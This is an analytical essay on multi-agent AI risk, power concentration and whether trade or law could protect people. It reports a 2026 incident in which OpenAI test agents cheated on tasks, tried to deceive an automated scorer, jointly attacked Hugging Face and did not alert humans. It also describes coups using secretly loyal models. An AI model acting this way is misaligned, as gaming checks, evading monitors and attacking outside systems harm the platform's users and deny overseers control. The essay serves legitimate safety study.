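Nobody can measure how alike superintelligences would be, but researchers have measured how often current models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors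 in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which makes it less likely that diversity will increase as AI improves.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging n forecasts whose errors have correlation r is worth about

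n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of additional models like them would be worth more than 1.3.

That figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who said 50% to everything would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently. The human figures also come from other research, so the comparison may not be fair. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of a much narrower subject, found that four model families, all trained on much the same web data, tended to misattribute the same features to writing systems, with an average correlation of 0.91.

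The models may agree because the same questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues used, but estimated a difficulty for each answer choice. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot that all the models shared would look like a hard question. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, then reappeared as they added models from other companies. They write that measuring monoculture is "hard precisely when monoculture exists", and they can't tell which explanation is right.

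Using one AI to check another doesn't help if both make the same mistake, whether because of their training or because the question is hard. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Similarly, ten developers working separately might all fail at alignment because it is a hard problem.

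Wrong answers in an exam are still weak evidence about goals, since two models can get the same date wrong and behave differently. Misbehaviour is better evidence. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. That suggests the companies' training methods share some faults, but not that their models have the same goals.

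### When do many copies count as one agent?

All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds. But copies with the same weights don't necessarily share a goal. When a chess program plays against itself, it uses the same weights to choose both sides' moves, and each side tries to win.

Whether copies of an AI would work together depends partly on whether their goals are about themselves or about the world. Copies that each aim to get a high score for themselves may compete, but if they all aim to fill the world with paperclips, one copy's success serves the others equally well. They would still need a way to coordinate, usually by communicating, although a copy may be able to predict what the others will do by working out what it would do in their place. They would also have to be willing to act together even when doing so left some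 of them worse off. Copies that met all these conditions would come close to the single agent in Bostrom's argument, wherever their computers were and whoever owned them.

The result of the test for dependence varies with what one changes. Changing one of a million copies would make almost no difference, but changing how the developer trained the model would alter all of them. Humanity's future could therefore depend on a single training run even if the copies never cooperated. That would be alarming, but it wouldn't establish the single-agent claim, which is about the choices of one agent. Sharing a training run wouldn't make the copies one agent, just as sharing most of their genes doesn't make humans one agent.

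### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents acted together without being asked. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on their ability to exploit software flaws, and each was meant to work alone. Some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

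Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents quickly worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject improperly obtained answers, so they set out to deceive it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

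The agents coordinated surprisingly well. While active, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board, and many recipients passed work on to others. Agents adopted conventions for claiming a job, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. Some ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. During the main part of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in.

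They also made mistakes. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its request to leave them alone. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

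This is strong evidence that a large number of agents can organise themselves within days, but much weaker evidence that AI systems in general would unite against people. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations. The agents had little reason to compete, since one agent's passing score didn't lower another's. Rival superintelligences that wanted the same land and electricity would have much more reason to compete. Agents that cooperate to pass a test also don't necessarily want power over people.

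The investigators also didn't find a common long-term goal. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the agents "were really not trying very hard" to be sneaky or play a long game. She is still alarmed, and thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that had come to light six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that a later group of agents could hide inside an AI company, bring newer models into its plans and gradually gain control of the company's work. The investigators didn't test whether these agents would have done anything like that.

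The incident is also evidence about whether a friendly minority of AIs would protect people. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account. But the investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. A few reasoned that they had no way to report the problem, though a developer could give agents one. The search was imperfect because the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read so much material.

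Coordination should be harder when it has to be secret. Military coups often fail because the plotters can't trust each other, and anyone they approach may report them. If a plot needs ten independent systems and each has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is again 65%. If the systems share a disposition to keep quiet, that chance could be close to zero. The agents in the OpenAI test didn't face this problem, since they were using an open message board and apparently had little fear of being reported.

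AI systems can also have a joint effect without conspiring. Jo and colleagues mention that firms using similar pricing algorithms may keep prices high without any agreement. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' choices had been unrelated. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates whom any employer would reject, but an applicant whom the models undervalued would gain little by trying another firm.

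### Bargains and wars between AI systems

Cotra writes that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if they had different goals.

Superintelligences could gain more by dividing what people own than by fighting each other. In a simple example, two equally strong systems each control 40 units of resources, and people control 20. A war between the systems would destroy 40 of the 100 units and leave the winner with the other 60, so each would get 30 on average by fighting. If they keep the peace and leave people alone, each has 40. If they also divide what people own, each has 50. People would therefore be safe only if resisting, or withdrawing their cooperation, could make each system lose more than the ten units it would gain.

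If the two systems can't trust each other's promises, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect, war between them becomes more likely but a joint plot against humanity becomes harder. Such a war could kill people even if no system meant to harm them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could be a "civilian casualty" of a long and pointless war, even if many of the systems were aligned.

They concede that one gamble on a single system might be safer than living with several that keep fighting. If a world of several superintelligences had a 2% chance each year of a war that killed everyone, humanity would have a 36% chance of surviving for 50 years and a 10% chance of surviving for about 114. Over any longer period, a single ruler with a 10% chance of being aligned would be the safer choice, provided an aligned ruler kept people safe for good. With an annual risk of 0.1%, reaching that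 point would take about 2,300 years. The case for several systems therefore depends as much on how peaceful they are as on how many are aligned.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

People could also lose control even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and consumer choice help too, but people have never had to rely on them alone. If AI takes over the work, these institutions will no longer need people and could drift away from what people want.

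The economy would probably change first. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because they work. Once AI is cheaper and better at most jobs, firms that keep human workers or insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. As wages disappear, companies will have less reason to make what people want.

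Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could feel like prosperity. If human income grew by 2% a year while the economy grew by 10%, people would be 81% richer after 30 years, but their share of all income would have fallen from 100% to about 10%. Absolute disempowerment might follow if AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy.

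Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated security forces would remove that check, and better surveillance could stop protests before they began.

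Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them. If AI systems could create ideas and share them with each other, an ideology could spread without human followers and do people far more harm. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody persona called Sydney. People wrote about it online, and that writing became part of the training data for later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the persona with little prompting.

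Trying to repair one of these institutions could weaken another. A government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but citizens would then come to depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of those profits lobbying against limits on it. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power.

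### Would people let it happen?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of this story are really about misaligned AI or about power passing to a small group of people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that people who lose their wages can still own capital. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied AI workers might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. People with money would remain the main customers for culture, whoever produced it.

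This is a good objection to the claim that everybody would lose out, but it gives people who own no capital little reason for optimism. Davidson accepts that wealth could become extremely concentrated. Even people who are rich at the start of an economic transformation may lose their influence. English landowners held much of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution, but a large part of the new industrial wealth went to other people.

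Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control. Aligned AI advisers would truthfully warn them of what was coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

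Better advisers may not be enough to produce an agreement. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with an aligned AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they might also race to commit themselves to threats, or reject a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually weaken their side. The co-author is unsure which would happen and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together, a question on which nobody has good evidence yet.

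Even Davidson describes a version that seems more plausible. In it, about twenty companies compete to sell AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and give them an advantage over their neighbours. They come to believe that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, and they dismiss warnings as attacks on their way of life. More cautious people own a shrinking share of everything. Davidson doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would spend years researching alignment. Those systems would either be aligned enough to help fix the problem or misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger.

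A slow process also gives people time to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that holds the process back. New technologies provoke political movements. People also act on what they expect to happen, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a bank. Jedlička therefore expects serious social conflict, perhaps before AI can replace most workers, and thinks the process could stall or reverse.

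Jedlička is surely right that some people would resist, but strikes and mutinies work only while somebody still needs human workers and soldiers. Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problems are clearer, which makes sense only if people notice the problems while they still have that leverage.

### Which claim survives?

Gradual disempowerment does not support the single-agent claim. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as a risk that no single agent or event causes. If one of a thousand AI-run companies decided to treat people generously, its competitors could take its customers and little would change, but people's prospects would be very different if all thousand did so. By the test for dependence, such a world fits the collective claim.

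The more evenly several superintelligences share power, the less difference any one of them makes by itself, but people could still depend on what they all do. The systems could also come to act as a single agent in two ways. They might turn out to be copies with a common goal and a willingness to act together, or rivals might make a binding agreement and set up a common authority to enforce it. Bostrom would call that authority a singleton, even though no system had defeated the others.

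Having several superintelligences would make people less dependent on any one of them, and perhaps safer, but not much less dependent on AI. To become much less dependent on AI, people would need to direct enough of the systems that human choices still made a large difference. The outcome would then depend heavily on which people directed them.

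## Would the power lie with the machine or with the people who control it?

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that could overrule everyone else, and the machine reliably obeys the company's chief executive. By the test for dependence, the single agent humanity depended on would be the executive, because different orders would change almost everything and it would hardly matter which equally obedient machine carried them out. If the machine ignored its orders and pursued goals of its own, the executive would be as powerless as everybody else.

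Alignment determines whether power lies with a superintelligence or with the people who control it. But developers can want something very different from what humanity wants. For example, a machine perfectly aligned with the chief executive of the company that built it might help overthrow an elected government.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two groups of experts who largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators could keep it under control. One group expects whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate the world. The other expects superintelligence to escape control and either kill people or permanently disempower them.

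| What the machine reliably does | Who holds the power |
|---|---|
| Obeys its operators | The operators |
| Pursues its own goals | The machine |
| Follows the law or a broad set of values | Partly whoever can write or change the rules, and partly the machine that interprets them |

A machine that followed the law even against its operators' wishes would leave some power with legislators, who could change the law, and with judges, if the machine accepted their rulings. But it would constantly have to apply the law's general wording to cases that lawmakers never considered. If nobody could amend the law or overrule the machine, its interpretation would be final.

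Operators could also give all the orders and still decide very little. A president who receives 500 recommendations a day, based on reasoning that no human can check, will probably approve most of them. The machine could then steer the country through its recommendations without ever disobeying an order. The operators would keep power only if the machine advised them honestly as well as obeying them.

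### How AI could make coups easier

In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. He needed soldiers and police to carry out his orders, and many of them moved slowly. Citizens blocked the troops' way, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within three hours.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more capable than the best human experts could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

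A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Armed forces will be cautious about fully autonomous weapons, but competition with other countries could push them to adopt the weapons too quickly. The leader might then press for systems that put the leader's commands first, even when they were illegal. A coup could also begin in government offices, where AI systems could help a leader watch opponents, censor them and spread propaganda until elections no longer threatened the leader. Strikes would achieve little afterwards. Dictators now have to keep their supporters happy, but the new ruler wouldn't, because even the people who had supported the coup would be replaceable.

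*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* adds that political scientists model coups as coordination games. Each officer has a good reason to do what they expect the others to do, whether that is joining the coup or staying in barracks. A crude calculation shows how much it helps a plotter to need fewer people. If a plot requires 20 officers and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that they all join is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If loyal machines replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Real officers watch each other, so their choices aren't independent, but a plotter with enough machines still has almost nobody to persuade.

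The leader of an AI project lacks a president's legal authority, but could give AI systems secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues describe a chief executive who has replaced most of the staff with obedient AI and tells it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models then give their successors the same loyalty. Governments and armies buy them, the models pass every security test, and later they act together. A few compromised systems could produce an entire workforce, whereas a human spy ring has to recruit its members one at a time. The scheme also needs no human accomplice who might confess.

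A small group could get a similar advantage just by keeping the best AI to itself. It could use the AI to design weapons, break into networks, plan strategy and persuade people, strengthening its position until it was ready for a coup. AI is already good at some of this. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* cites a UK government study which found that models in ordinary chats were more persuasive than expert canvassers.

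These arguments are about what would be possible with AI that doesn't yet exist. The first route also requires governments to put machines in nearly all the posts from which people could stop a coup, which they are unlikely to do quickly. But secret loyalties would make replacing only some of these people more dangerous, because officials might think the machines were loyal to them.

### Who would be likely to take control?

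In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

If the chance that both of those assumptions hold is 50%, Torges's figure adds 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk. If better alignment research raises that chance to 80%, the figure adds 18.4 points. Solving alignment would make rule by a misaligned machine less likely, but it would also give would-be dictators a machine they could trust.

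Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its rulers wouldn't need a coup, since they already run the country. They could also be few enough to fall under Torges's threshold. The Politburo that the Chinese Communist Party chose in 2022 had 24 members, just under the limit. But China would first have to get ahead. Its models trail by months, and Forethought estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power. Even if an autocracy took the lead, it would still have to overcome other countries' nuclear weapons.

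The other main route to seizing power is an alliance between the head of government in a democracy and a leading AI company. The leader commands an army, and the company has the machines that could replace reluctant soldiers. They would have to get past courts, legislators, officers and the company's own employees, any of whom might expose them early on. They would also have to finish before voters removed the leader, or stop them from doing so.

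Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company have a combined chance of about 8%. Torges considers them less likely mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see that the company is becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The company would also start from a small economic base, since no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

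The 23% is a rough estimate. Torges gives wide ranges and explains that the figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into parts can expose a mistake, but the parts are still guesses, and small changes in them can change the result a lot. If a route requires five steps and each has a 60% chance of success, the route has a chance of about 8%. At 50% per step the chance is about 3%, and at 70% it is about 17%. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because it rests partly on the fact that governments have armies and companies don't.

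The total also depends on how one defines concentrated power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* sets no maximum number of rulers, but requires that a single actor or small group severely disempower most people in a way that becomes entrenched. An oligarchy of 500 families might meet that definition without counting toward Torges's 23%.

### Would governments step in first?

Cotra worries more about the companies. She writes that if the army and police came to rely on one company's AI, and the company had trained it to obey the chief executive, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. A company that kept its best system to itself could also use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

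Linch, a reader of Cotra's article, thinks governments are much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. The executive branch might then decide which models a company could release and what goals and rules it trained them to follow. This would prevent a company from ruling the country, but it would give a president control of the most powerful AI on top of an army, a police force and the tax system. Linch acknowledges that nationalisation has its own problems of concentrated power and safety. A government at least has a constitution and must hold elections, but these protect people mainly because officials and soldiers enforce them, and loyal AI could replace those officials and soldiers.

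The American government has been slow to take control so far. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that executives of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Without reports, the government could easily miss the moment when a company becomes too powerful, especially if the takeoff happens inside existing data centres. This is a reason to put the probability of the company routes somewhat above 8%.

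Governments can change course quickly when they feel threatened, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon didn't take over the company or its models, and it had little need to because rival suppliers were available. Taking over the company would be much more tempting if no rival had comparable models.

### Is a human ruler better than a misaligned machine?

In a LessWrong post introducing their report, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out how similar an AI takeover is to an AI-enabled coup. In a takeover, misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself, while in a coup it seizes power for a small group that controls it. The group might start with the country that leads in AI and then take over the rest of the world. Davidson and colleagues consider coups about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected, and say that one person ruling the world might be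 even worse than a machine doing so.

Most people would probably guess that a human ruler would be safer than a machine. A human needs breathable air and a habitable planet, and nearly always cares about somebody. Even slight goodwill could be enough to make everyone comfortable. Giving eight billion people $100,000 a year each would cost $800 trillion, which is about six times what the world produces now but would be only 0.6% of output if AI made the economy a thousand times larger. A machine with a little goodwill could do the same, but if the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence might have none, and people would be using land and energy that it wanted for something else.

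On the other hand, someone willing to overthrow a government and rule the world is likely to be unusually ruthless. People also enjoy dominating others, bear grudges and sometimes want their enemies to suffer. A machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi might kill everyone, but it would have no reason to torment them. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Developers train models on a huge amount of human writing and try to make them honest and considerate, so a machine that disobeyed its developers might still keep some of that honesty and consideration.

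The comparison therefore depends on how bad we think the worst human rulers would be. Suppose someone scores extinction at 0, a tolerable dictatorship at 20 and a cruel one that lasts indefinitely at −100. They should prefer a human ruler to a machine that would certainly kill everyone only if the chance of the cruel dictatorship is below one in six. If they scored the cruel dictatorship at −20 instead, the limit would be one in two.

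Absolute power would remove most of the reasons a ruler now has to listen to criticism. An optimist could reply that tyrants are often cruel because they are afraid, and that a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals could safely be kind and would have centuries to improve. History offers no direct test of this, because no ruler has ever been that secure. If only a few people ruled, they would also have few ideas to draw on. *The value of moral diversity* suggests that a variety of values among those in power makes moral trade possible, in which each person gives way on what matters less to them. Variety also plausibly helps them reflect on what they want.

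It may also be hard to tell which kind of takeover is happening. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about 80,000 Hours' overview, reports a complaint that most takeovers would involve both people and machines seeking power. An AI might manipulate a general who believed he was using it to win a coup. Manipulating him would be easier for the machine than fighting an army. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force, and thinks people in AI safety greatly underestimate how hard that would be. If Steckler is right, a misaligned system would have more reason to work through someone who already commanded soldiers.

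For people alive at the time, it would matter enormously whether their ruler, human or machine, wanted them alive. Some people argue that the difference between human and machine rule hardly matters because humanity would lose most of the value of its future in either case, which may be true on the scale of millions of years.

### Spreading the power, and what it costs

Cotra has two proposals to keep a leading company from becoming too powerful. The law could require AI companies to let anyone buy every model the companies use internally. It could also require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a model to do otherwise. A third party would have to check that companies complied with either rule.

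A rule that made AI companies sell every model they build would stop a company from keeping a superior system to itself, and customers could use the system to defend themselves. But a company that runs ten million copies of a model will get much more from it than a customer who can afford a hundred. Even open models need chips, which come from a handful of suppliers. A system that can design weapons is also dangerous to sell, so a company might add filters for customers while its own staff used the system without them. That would restore much of the advantage the rule was meant to remove.

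Training models to obey the law would constrain governments as well as companies, so it would still be useful if Linch is right about nationalisation. But it would be hard to do well. If AI soldiers had been sent to the South Korean parliament, they would have had minutes to judge a decree that the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on. If they had trusted the president's reading of the law, they would have helped him. A leader with a large enough majority could also change the law first and then take over legally.

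*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) suggests borrowing the safeguards armies use for nuclear weapons, which pose a similar problem. Cryptographic checks can ensure that machines act only on genuine orders. Limiting how many machines each part of the command system can reach would keep one hacked or disloyal part from taking control of the whole force. Neither measure would stop a genuine order from a president who wanted to be a dictator. To prevent that, an army would have to require agreement from several people before using force, or use machines that refuse clearly illegal orders. Adopting any of these safeguards usually requires commanders' consent. Commanders have good reason to adopt checks that protect their own control but often resist ones that limit it, so the safeguards most useful against a coup are the least likely to be in place.

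Buying AI from several independent companies would help too. Davidson and colleagues recommend this for critical government systems, along with audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of the most advanced models. A chief executive who had corrupted one company's models would then face other companies' models without that loyalty. Buying from several companies works only if their models are about equally capable.

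Keeping several companies evenly matched would be difficult, and Cotra points out that it makes a misaligned machine more likely, because each developer in a close race has less time to make its systems safe. A developer with a two-year lead could spend one year on alignment and still be ahead, but the same lead might let it dominate everyone else.

A race between AI developers could make a human takeover less likely but loss of control more likely. In a hypothetical example, a single developer with a long lead has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI. If it keeps control, there is a 40% chance that a few people use the AI to take over. The chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. With several developers running close together, the risk of a human takeover if they keep control falls to 15%. If haste raises the risk of losing control to 30%, the chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.85,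 or about 60%, so the race is safer. If haste raises it to 50%, the chance falls to about 43%, and the single developer is safer. The two are equally safe when the risk of losing control in the race is about 44%.

These numbers are invented, and adding them assumes both failures are equally bad. Someone who thinks a human ruler would be far better than a misaligned machine should be less willing to accept haste in order to spread power. The choice would be easier if the rivals could all slow down together, because they would have time for safety work without any one of them ending up in charge.

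## Could trade, law or property protect people without power?

Most people won't have power, whoever ends up with it, but they may still be safe. A pensioner can't fight off stronger neighbours or an army, yet usually keeps their house and savings. Some economists and philosophers hope that trade, law and property could protect people from superintelligent machines in a similar way, even if the machines felt no goodwill towards them.

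### Trading with someone who is better at everything

An AI better than people at every job could still have reason to trade with them, as economists have known since David Ricardo, two centuries ago. Suppose a person and an AI can each spend an hour producing either food or computer code.

| | Food per hour | Code per hour | Code given up for each unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |
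| AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

Suppose an AI is better than a person at producing both food and code. In an hour, the person can produce one unit of either, while the AI gives up 10 units of code for each unit of food it produces. The person gives up less code to produce food, which economists call a *comparative advantage*. If the person trades the AI a unit of food for 5 units of code, the person gets 5 units for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI gives up 5 units instead of 10. Both are better off at any rate between 1 and 10 units of code per unit of food.

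An AI can still gain from trading with people however capable it becomes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are always more primes to find, so the AI may prefer to keep its chips searching and give people something, perhaps a vaccine formula, in return for maintaining the servers.

The person's earnings may still be tiny compared with the AI's. At the best possible price, the person earns 10 units of code for an hour's work, which is 1% of what the AI produces in an hour. If the AI became ten times better at code alone, the person could charge up to 100 units, but that would still be 1%. If the AI got better at producing food, the percentage would fall.

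Whether anyone can live on 1% of the AI's hourly price depends on how high that price is. If chips are so scarce that an hour of the AI's time costs $10,000, the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If anyone can run another copy for $2 an hour, competition will push the price down to about $2, and the person will earn at most 2 cents. Both sides gain from trade in either case, but as Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* points out, the theory doesn't predict how they will divide the gains.

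### Could people live on their wages?

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model to show how wages could fall that far. Output is

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ,

where A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AI can do every job, each new AI system adds to L.

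In a production function with exponents of 0.5 for labour, 0.4 for capital and 0.1 for land, wages fall by 90% if AI makes labour a hundred times as plentiful and nothing else changes. If capital also becomes a hundred times as plentiful, wages fall by only 37%, because land is then the only input that hasn't grown. Better technology could make up for the smaller fall, so wages might well rise for years.

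Technology can't keep improving at a steady rate forever, and land and energy will stay limited. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not remain below subsistence for long, because workers starved and labour became scarcer. If AI workers cost less to keep running than a human does, wages could stay below subsistence. A 2025 Epoch AI article guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

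Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people now keep far fewer horses, largely for entertainment. Unlike horses, people could live on dividends or benefits, as long as companies and governments kept paying people whose work they no longer needed.

### Why trade when you can take?

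The theory of comparative advantage compares trading with being left alone. A contributor to the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* notes that the theory doesn't rule out a third possibility, in which one side gains even more by killing the other and taking its goods.

An AI can gain far more by stealing a person's resources than by trading with them. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. If the AI instead stole the 10,000 joules the person would have spent on the video, it could make 500 videos, and it would gain a thousand times as much energy as the trade would save it.

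An AI's owner might displace people without stealing from them. If the land that feeds one person could power an AI that does a hundred times as much work, the AI's owner could pay a much higher rent than that person could. A landowner could sell the land and live comfortably, but a tenant would have to leave. Owning land would then protect people better than working would.

Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. An AI short of computer chips has a reason to hire people, because people don't need chips to survive. But an AI short of energy competes with people for something they do need. It would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

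### Would machines respect human property?

In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that people should worry less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether both live under the same law. People choosing a country to retire to want low prices and safety from theft. They don't look for weak or stupid inhabitants, or study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Once machines are vastly more capable than people, everyone will be like a retiree, with few skills to sell but some property. Hanson thinks people could live comfortably for a long time in a very rich economy if the machines keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves.

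Katja Grace at first doubted that law could protect people without power, then worked out how it might in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*. On her account, law works because a very large group commits itself to taking the victim's side in smaller conflicts. This creates two obstacles to robbing a minority, and neither depends on anyone being kind. The robbers must first win over members who hold most of the group's power, and anyone they approach might report them. They would also know that success would set a precedent, and that they could be in the next minority to be robbed.

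In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi points out that the other 49 US states could change the Constitution to take all of Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property, and would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse. The same fear could keep AI systems from taking people's property, even if human work were worthless to them.

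AI systems might leave people's property alone for fear that seizing it would set a precedent for seizing their own. Suppose a hundred equally powerful systems own 90% of the world's wealth and people own 10%. If the systems seized the people's share and divided it equally, each would go from 0.9% of the total to 1%. Each system would be worse off on average if the precedent created more than a 10% chance that it would later lose everything. If people owned only 0.1%, a chance just above 0.1% would be enough to deter the theft. People might therefore be safer owning a small share of a rich economy than a large share, because the systems would gain less by robbing them.

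But this would deter AI systems only if they expected theft from humans to lead to theft among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that they wouldn't expect this. AI systems could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as a farmer can take a hen's eggs without getting a reputation as a thief. They might also be able to inspect each other's minds to check whom to trust. Assadi replies that neural networks are too opaque for such inspection to settle every question of trust. He also thinks skill at making deals matters less than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and gives the example that Amazon doesn't seize the stock of an ice cream seller on a beach, who is far less sophisticated.

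The United States made treaties with the Cherokees, then under Andrew Jackson took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this a serious mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises and made later wars worse. Yet white settlers went on trusting their own land titles, because everyone could see who the victims were and the settlers had little reason to fear that they would be next.

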